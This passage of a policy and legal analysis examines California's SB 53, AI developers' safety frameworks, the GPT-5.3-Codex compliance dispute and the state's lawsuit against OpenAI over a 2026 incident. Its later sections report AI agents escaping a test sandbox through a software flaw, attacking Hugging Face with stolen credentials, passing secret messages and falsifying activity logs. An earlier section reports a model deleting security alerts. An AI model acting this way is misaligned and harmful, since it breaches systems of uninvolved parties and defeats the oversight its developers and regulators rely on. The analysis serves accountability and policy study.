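| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse. Estimating the risk from a new model is a hard scientific problem, but any large company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was also zero. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers.

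SB 53 would not have required most of these companies to write much more, and some of the twelve, possibly including Cohere, may be too small for its main duties to apply.

The results are already out of date for the company that scored highest. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's among the twelve. Anthropic has since issued at least five versions, from 3.0 in February to 3.4 in July 2026 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)). On the same criteria, Anthropic would probably gain points for its Risk Reports and lose some for withdrawing the pause commitment and no longer specifying safeguards far in advance. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 and began rewriting its safety rules after its models attacked Hugging Face in July.

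### One document for the law and another for the public

Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a voluntary policy and a separate compliance document. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect.

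Anthropic said in its announcement that the new document would be used to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also wrote that the law kept safety commitments from being "abandoned quietly". Two months later, it publicly dropped its best-known commitment and explained why.

The compliance document covers some risks that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves out, including cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. But Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Illinois will require roughly that kind of audit from 2028.

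OpenAI is even more explicit about the division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under California's law and that OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it confirmed that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond those requirements.

Some of the commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework are firm enough to enforce:

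| OpenAI's commitment | What would clearly break it |
| --- | --- |
| Test covered models before deployment | Skipping the tests |
| Not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels | Deploying a model that OpenAI itself had judged too risky |
| Document why the remaining risk is acceptable | Having no written justification |
| Put "appropriate" safeguards in place | Perhaps only having none |
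| Encrypt the weights of unreleased models | Storing them unencrypted |
| Run models in sandboxes, with restricted outbound connections by default | Routinely running them without these limits |
| Seek outside experts' input, which OpenAI "may" do | Nothing |
| Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Missing the deadline |

This document is better than Developer B's. It rules out deploying a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous, and some of its tiers are fairly precise. One biological and chemical tier begins when a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, rivals' releases cannot raise it. The document also has no clause for lowering safeguards in response to a competitor.

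OpenAI's document doesn't define "acceptable" or list the safeguards that each tier requires. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no tiers for harmful manipulation. A company could follow the document and still release a model that most experts would hold back. In the EU, the document is only the public summary of a fuller framework, so European officials may see firmer commitments than Californians do.

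### Did liability push promises out of the binding text?

Some evidence suggests that it did. Both companies responded to SB 53 by designating a separate document as the one that counts under the law. OpenAI put its legal department in charge of the process for updating that document. A company whose lawyers expect fines for broken promises has an obvious reason to make fewer promises there.

A company can also have an innocent reason for keeping its voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires. Anthropic's voluntary policy addresses threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, while California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers much smaller disasters. The law also requires material on incidents and other subjects that a voluntary policy might omit. Anthropic says it separates the two because it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central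 measures and deal with other legal requirements elsewhere. This doesn't explain why the enforceable document should contain weaker safeguards.

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, which it had already separated from its SB 53 framework, and gave competition as the reason, so it would be wrong to attribute the removal to liability. No enforceable California framework existed before 2026, so neither company removed promises from one. Both companies left their stricter promises out of the new documents from the start.

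Even if Anthropic had used its Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, SB 53 would not have stopped it from changing a promise in the policy. The law would have required Anthropic to publish the new version and a justification, and it published both on the day the change took effect. The law would only have prohibited it from ignoring the old promise while that promise was still in force.

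The voluntary policies still have some legal force in California because SB 53 bans misleading statements. If Anthropic told the public that it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue without citing the compliance document. The ban requires a company to be honest about its voluntary promises, but the company can stop making them at any time.

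## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute: who decides what a framework means

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Within days The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring its own safety framework. This was the first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework, read correctly, did not require the safeguards the group said were missing.

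The document in dispute was the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance document until May. Its public reply in February was about what the framework meant, and OpenAI did not claim that the framework fell outside SB 53.

### A "High" rating as a precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

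OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three kinds of test behind the rating: hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on a computer network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed the threshold on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

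In one of the three scenarios that the model failed, it had to get past a network's defences without setting off too many alerts. It set them off, found a key to the alert system in a log, deleted the alerts and took the target data. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. A model with these skills and goals of its own might also disable its developer's monitoring. The framework's safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) are meant to address this danger.

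### The framework's wording and OpenAI's reading

The dispute is about when OpenAI owes those safeguards.

| | Wording of the framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's reading in the system card, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the safeguards | Large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity | The same, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Role of long-range autonomy | Part of the description of the risk; showing that a model lacks it is one way to meet the safeguard standard | A condition that must hold before OpenAI owes any safeguards |
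| What happens if nobody can measure autonomy | OpenAI must meet the standard in another way | OpenAI owes no safeguards unless other evidence points to autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. The framework's entry for High cybersecurity has a risk column and a safeguards column. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, which describes how an autonomous model could get around sandboxes and monitoring. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without making autonomy a condition.

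OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Safeguards respond to risks, and misalignment safeguards address only one risk in that entry, the one involving autonomy. A separate table also lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, in which OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model is High in any area. But that table also weakens OpenAI's reading. If autonomy plus any High rating already leads to misalignment safeguards, the separate requirement for cybersecurity would add very little under that reading.

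The best evidence that the wording was unclear comes from a critic of the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards. In a footnote, it considered whether autonomy might also be needed and found the result confusing. The post was written before the dispute, when nobody had a side to defend. The critics still have the better reading, because the requirement is unconditional and the framework gives autonomy a different role, but calling the text unambiguous goes too far.

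### Judging autonomy without a test for it

Under its previous framework, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main categories. The 2025 version moved long-range autonomy to a list of research categories because OpenAI considered the threat models not mature enough. OpenAI promised to measure the main categories at every covered deployment, but not the research categories. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly objected at the time in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* because autonomy was "emerging rapidly".

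Ten months later, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it still had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, it is hard to know what score would have persuaded OpenAI that the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

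Other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made about autonomy.

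Other evidence supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, and its sabotage tests were short exercises in which Apollo told the model to do damage. Working on a problem for many hours is also easier than running a whole attack without human direction. OpenAI may well have been right, but it had no good way to show this.

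Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* pointed out that OpenAI applied a stricter rule to hacking than to autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that rating, but it did not treat the model as autonomous even though it could not rule that out either. The framework did not clearly require the same caution in both cases, but the reason for caution is the same. The measurement problem also extends well beyond OpenAI. In Transformer's *Going in blind*, Chris Painter of METR worried that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

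OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring happened after the fact, so it could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the framework requires the company to show that its safeguards are sufficient. There was little dispute about what OpenAI had done, so the allegation depended mostly on whether the framework required more.

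### The allegation and the replies

Nolan (2026) reported both sides on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since its previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

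OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Its spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on the proxy tests. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment. OpenAI accepted that its wording was ambiguous and said a note in the system card had clarified it. In the note, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy.

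Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, rejected this explanation. In his view, OpenAI could have admitted it had not followed its plan, or updated the plan before the release, but chose instead to call the criteria ambiguous. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz reported that Steven Adler, who made his own inquiry, also found the explanation unconvincing.

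Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He explained that a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, follow it and be honest about it, and that the company can change the plan as needed. His description matches the statute. If OpenAI had added one sentence about autonomy to its framework and published the change in time with a justification, it would have removed the basis for the allegation without making the model any safer.

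### Who interprets a self-written rule?

Before a release, OpenAI itself decides what its Preparedness Framework means. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board's safety committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but both are part of the company. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle a dispute over the framework's meaning before a model ships.

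After a release, the attorney general can sue and a judge can decide what the framework means. No court has yet interpreted a framework under SB 53, so it is unclear how much weight a judge would give OpenAI's "intended meaning." In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. That approach would suit a law meant to inform the public, because outsiders can rely only on the published words. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain.

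If ambiguity is a good defence, companies will gain from making unclear promises. If courts read unclear promises strictly, companies will have a reason to write clearly, but they can do that by promising less.

The note in the system card was probably not a valid amendment to the framework. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides whether to adopt them. SB 53's 30-day rule would also have required OpenAI to publish the revised framework itself. OpenAI instead published a note about what it had meant and promised to be more explicit in "future versions".

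If the note only clarified the rule, OpenAI didn't need to amend its framework, but the note is then just OpenAI's opinion about a text that a court can interpret for itself. If the note changed the rule, OpenAI had until about March 7 to publish a revised framework, and a promise to publish one later would not meet that deadline. OpenAI could argue that the law lets a change take effect before the revised text appears, but that would be hard to reconcile with its claim that it had changed nothing.

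SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover conduct, so it would not answer The Midas Project's central charge that OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework. The exception would matter if the attorney general argued that OpenAI had misled the public by claiming to comply. OpenAI would then have a decent defence, because an outside critic had found the same passage confusing in 2025 and the company had disclosed both its reading of the passage and the limits of its monitoring.

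That openness also helped expose OpenAI to the allegation. Mowshowitz believed the company had broken the law, but complained that SB 53 was punishing it for having good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. He also thought the possible fines, perhaps a few million dollars, were too small to justify delaying the release by even a day. In his view, the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain than a complaint about a voluntary policy.

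### What happened to the allegation

The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the allegation since. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex, though California claims more generally in the suit that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

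OpenAI does not seem to have published its promised clarification by the summer. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) still listed protection against misaligned models among the safeguards that a High rating triggers. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI's February defence would not easily cover them. Johnston asked, "so where are the safeguards now". A separate dispute began over whether those models had reached the Critical threshold. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged the earlier model.

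By September, OpenAI had begun monitoring its new Astra model for misalignment whenever it was used as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity, which the February system could not do. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules that summer, but it is unclear whether the rewrite has settled when the framework requires such protection.

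### Watchdogs as readers

The Midas Project, which has no legal powers and had no access to OpenAI's internal files, made its case by comparing two public documents. The framework specified a capability level and the safeguard that went with it, and the system card disclosed that OpenAI was treating the model as High and that the monitoring fell short. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the group would have struggled to argue that the release was illegal, though it could still have called it reckless.

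The group compares other companies' promises with their releases in the same way, and publishes the results on a site called Watchtower. Gallagher describes a rule in xAI's framework against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on an honesty benchmark. In August 2025, a week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect, but the 50% limit made the apparent breach easy for anyone to see.

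Google's framework makes a vaguer promise, so the group had a weaker case there. The framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google first told the group that the older model's evaluations applied, then said it had also run additional ones. An outsider could not easily prove that the new capabilities were "meaningful", or check the additional evaluations.

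Watchdogs can therefore find a possible breach for free and make a company explain itself within days, but they cannot demand internal evidence or make anyone rule on the explanation. Their work has also become harder at OpenAI, because its May compliance document has no equivalent of the line that The Midas Project accused the company of breaking.

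## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got onto the internet and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, citing two much older laws.

### What happened in July

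To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the test in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials. They were apparently trying to get the answers to the test.

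About 700 AI agents (AI systems that use software tools with little human direction) took part in the attack. It lasted roughly two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had carried out the attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it.

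OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the researchers found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report therefore could not settle what OpenAI knew before the attack and what it did about it, which matters a great deal for liability.

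### The reporting threshold

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

Three of the law's four categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these, so OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it under those categories. The legislature chose this outcome through a late amendment, listed in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

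The fourth kind, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes this deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exclusion is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking, and KQED also pointed out that nobody told the models to leave the sandbox. If agents falsified their logs to avoid detection, OpenAI probably could not rely on the exclusion.

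It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Exposing five datasets falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the clause depends on how much the risk had grown. SB 53 counts unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a model can create catastrophic risk. Snow also spoke about two weeks before the researchers published their evidence of falsified logs. His answer may have been reasonable given what the office knew then, but it looks weaker now.

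Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a year without reports means that developers had no reportable incidents or failed to report them.

This is a serious problem for a law meant to inform later policy. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing laws like SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The public learned about this incident from the victim, OpenAI and researchers OpenAI had invited in. California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach but has no similar rule for a company whose models carry out the hack.

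According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website. New York's act will have the same gap when it takes effect in January. The European Commission has also sent OpenAI questions. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

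### Would SB 1047 have done better?

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law, though he didn't consider the work finished. After more incidents became public, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act.

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's reporting rule covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Either had to be reported if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on five datasets did not make mass casualties or $500 million in damage more likely.

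It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a dangerous model exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. Its duty of reasonable care might have applied to the weak sandbox, and its annual audits, due to begin in 2026, would have given an outsider a chance to inspect it. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have started the work on mandatory audits and on a duty to prevent incidents like this. An auditor might easily have missed a previously unknown software flaw, but would have had a better chance of noticing that OpenAI was not watching some of its tests.

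Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the state had designed it "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna said the federal government should regulate AI instead. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### Had the models reached "Critical"?

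In February, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the Preparedness Framework's High threshold required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack raised a similar question about the higher Critical threshold. At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for a Critical model. Several safety experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the attack appeared to have crossed that threshold.

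A model reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

| What the framework describes | Why the attack might qualify | Why it might not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | The models found and used at least one unknown flaw | The wording may require graver flaws, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system |
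| Success against "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They got through OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face | Two companies may not be "many", and their systems may not be "critical" |
| No human intervention | They reportedly operated on their own for days | Little room for doubt |
| Or: a novel attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal | They found their own way out and chose Hugging Face themselves | Stolen credentials are a familiar method, and OpenAI had told the models to hack |

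The last row fits the attack best because it doesn't require many targets or flaws of every severity. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, though he also raised the doubt about severity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. That seems fair, since few outsiders could name a clearer warning sign short of a disaster.

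OpenAI's spokesperson did not give Nolan a direct answer in July, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company's previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were High rather than Critical. The announcement did not explain how that rating was consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, and it did not specifically discuss the more capable unreleased model that had also taken part.

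The same announcement gave a different rating to Astra, a newer model that had no part in the attack. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, so it took precautions based on preliminary tests. It kept a lower rating for a model that had already helped attack a real company.

### Which document contained the promise to halt

By July the promise to halt was probably not enforceable under SB 53, because it is in the Preparedness Framework and not in the separate compliance document that OpenAI had published in May. The top cybersecurity tier in the compliance document uses almost exactly the same words as the Critical threshold, but OpenAI does not promise there to stop development. It promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

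In the legal document, OpenAI makes two promises that bear on the attack: that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default, and that it continuously monitors the environments around its frontier models. OpenAI could argue that it kept the first promise because it did use a sandbox with restricted connections, even though the sandbox failed. OpenAI might therefore pass a consistency check on this point.

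The promise of monitoring is more awkward for OpenAI, which later admitted that it had not monitored every training and testing run that used tools. It could reply that the promise covered ordinary computer security, not the behaviour of each agent. It could also argue that the document mainly covers models it has already released. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by the time it disclosed the attack, than for the unreleased model.

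### OpenAI's pauses and its rewrite

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work piece by piece under tighter controls. On August 7 it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced broader measures on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. A new monitoring system would also check models' internal activity and pass concerns to automated investigators. If staff couldn't show within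 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. It had not used this monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

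Some Astra training continued under these measures because it met the new security requirements, although a reader of the Preparedness Framework might have expected a complete halt. OpenAI has two defences based on the framework's wording. First, it had found only that Critical capability was possible. Second, it had promised to halt until it had specified suitable standards, and it could claim to have done so when it announced stricter controls. On that reading, a halt could end as soon as OpenAI had written the standards. But the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks of a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

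Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and intended to involve outside organisations. The Next Web reported that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, a change it described as streamlining. Because OpenAI had designated a different document under SB 53, it could revise or remove the promise to halt without following the law's 30-day rule.

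The pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept expensive delays that no regulator has ordered. They are weaker evidence that publishing a framework changes what a developer does. OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra's rating under the framework as reasons for acting, but it was also facing heavy public criticism and had a strong practical reason to act, since its own agents had just compromised part of its research network.

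### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the company's nonprofit and for-profit parts, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

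The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, the first of which is California's Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. "Unfair" is a looser standard, and one test courts have used weighs the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it.

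The second is the state's law on public nuisance. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as the use of a river or road. The state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end it. The duty not to create a nuisance doesn't depend on any promise, so a factory that poisons a river cannot defend itself by saying it never promised to keep the river clean.

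SB 53 is not in the caption, but Bonta could still use a violation of it, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under that law.

### Misleading assurances and unsafe testing

Bonta makes two kinds of allegation, and OpenAI could defeat one without defeating the other. No court has tested either.

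| | Misleading assurances | Unsafe testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegation | OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, which was misleading | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight |
| Main question | Was the public likely to be deceived? | Did the testing unreasonably endanger the public? |
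| Most natural legal basis | "Fraudulent" business practices | Public nuisance, and perhaps "unfair" practices |
| Use of OpenAI's published policies | They contain promises to compare with its conduct | They may show that it understood the danger |
| If OpenAI had published no assurances | The claim would probably fail | The claim could still go ahead |

OpenAI's admissions support the first kind of allegation. The company has acknowledged gaps in its monitoring, and Bonta alleges that it failed to follow its internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these figures are right, investigators learned of dozens of incidents that months of SB 53 reporting had not made public.

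The assurances still have to be specific enough to mislead. A company that says it takes safety seriously has promised very little, and OpenAI did use sandboxes and monitor some of its work. Bonta has a better case if he can find a specific statement, such as a claim that OpenAI constantly supervised a certain kind of test, and show that it was false when OpenAI made it.

On the unsafe-testing allegation, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that the agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

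Few people have suffered measurable harm so far, which weakens the nuisance claim. Bonta answers that a future escape could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer system or the internet. A judge might accept that risk as an interference with a right shared by the whole public, or might find it too speculative and object that the same argument would make almost any badly secured computer network a public nuisance.

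### OpenAI's response and the possible remedies

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has also said the July incident did not affect customer data, its products or its service.

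The argument that every lab has this problem might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But a widespread problem is also easier to foresee. The argument also does not rebut the claim about misleading assurances, because OpenAI could have told the public that nobody knew how to contain such models reliably.

Pusateri describes OpenAI as an open company, which conflicts with Bonta's account of the investigation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The court may have to resolve this dispute before the larger questions, since the missing records could show what OpenAI knew before July.

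The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, two defendants would together owe $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who read a misleading assurance, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

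A court order might matter more than the money. If Bonta wins on nuisance, a judge could require OpenAI to use specified isolation or monitoring whenever it tests a dangerous model. The order would mandate safety conduct for one company, and the judge would have to decide what to require with help from expert witnesses. OpenAI could oppose such an order by arguing that its new safeguards have already removed the danger.

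The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on November 23 that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not due before mid-December.

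Four advocacy groups brought a similar case in the same court a few days before Bonta sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot say it was singled out in that case. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

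The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also quote Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Both statements could help show that a company knew about the danger, though neither is a promise.

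### Promises as evidence

If Developer B's models had carried out the same attack, the attorney general would struggle to show that B had misled anyone, because B promised only to "consider appropriate measures". He could still bring the nuisance claim on the same terms as against OpenAI, because that claim depends on how B ran its tests. General law therefore limits even a developer that promises nothing, though how strictly won't be known until a court applies it to AI testing.

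A published framework could help the state with that claim too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had described since April 2025 how an autonomous model with strong hacking skills might get around sandboxes and monitoring, so OpenAI would find it hard to persuade a judge that nobody could have expected such an escape. Even B would have some trouble arguing this, because SB 53 requires every large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

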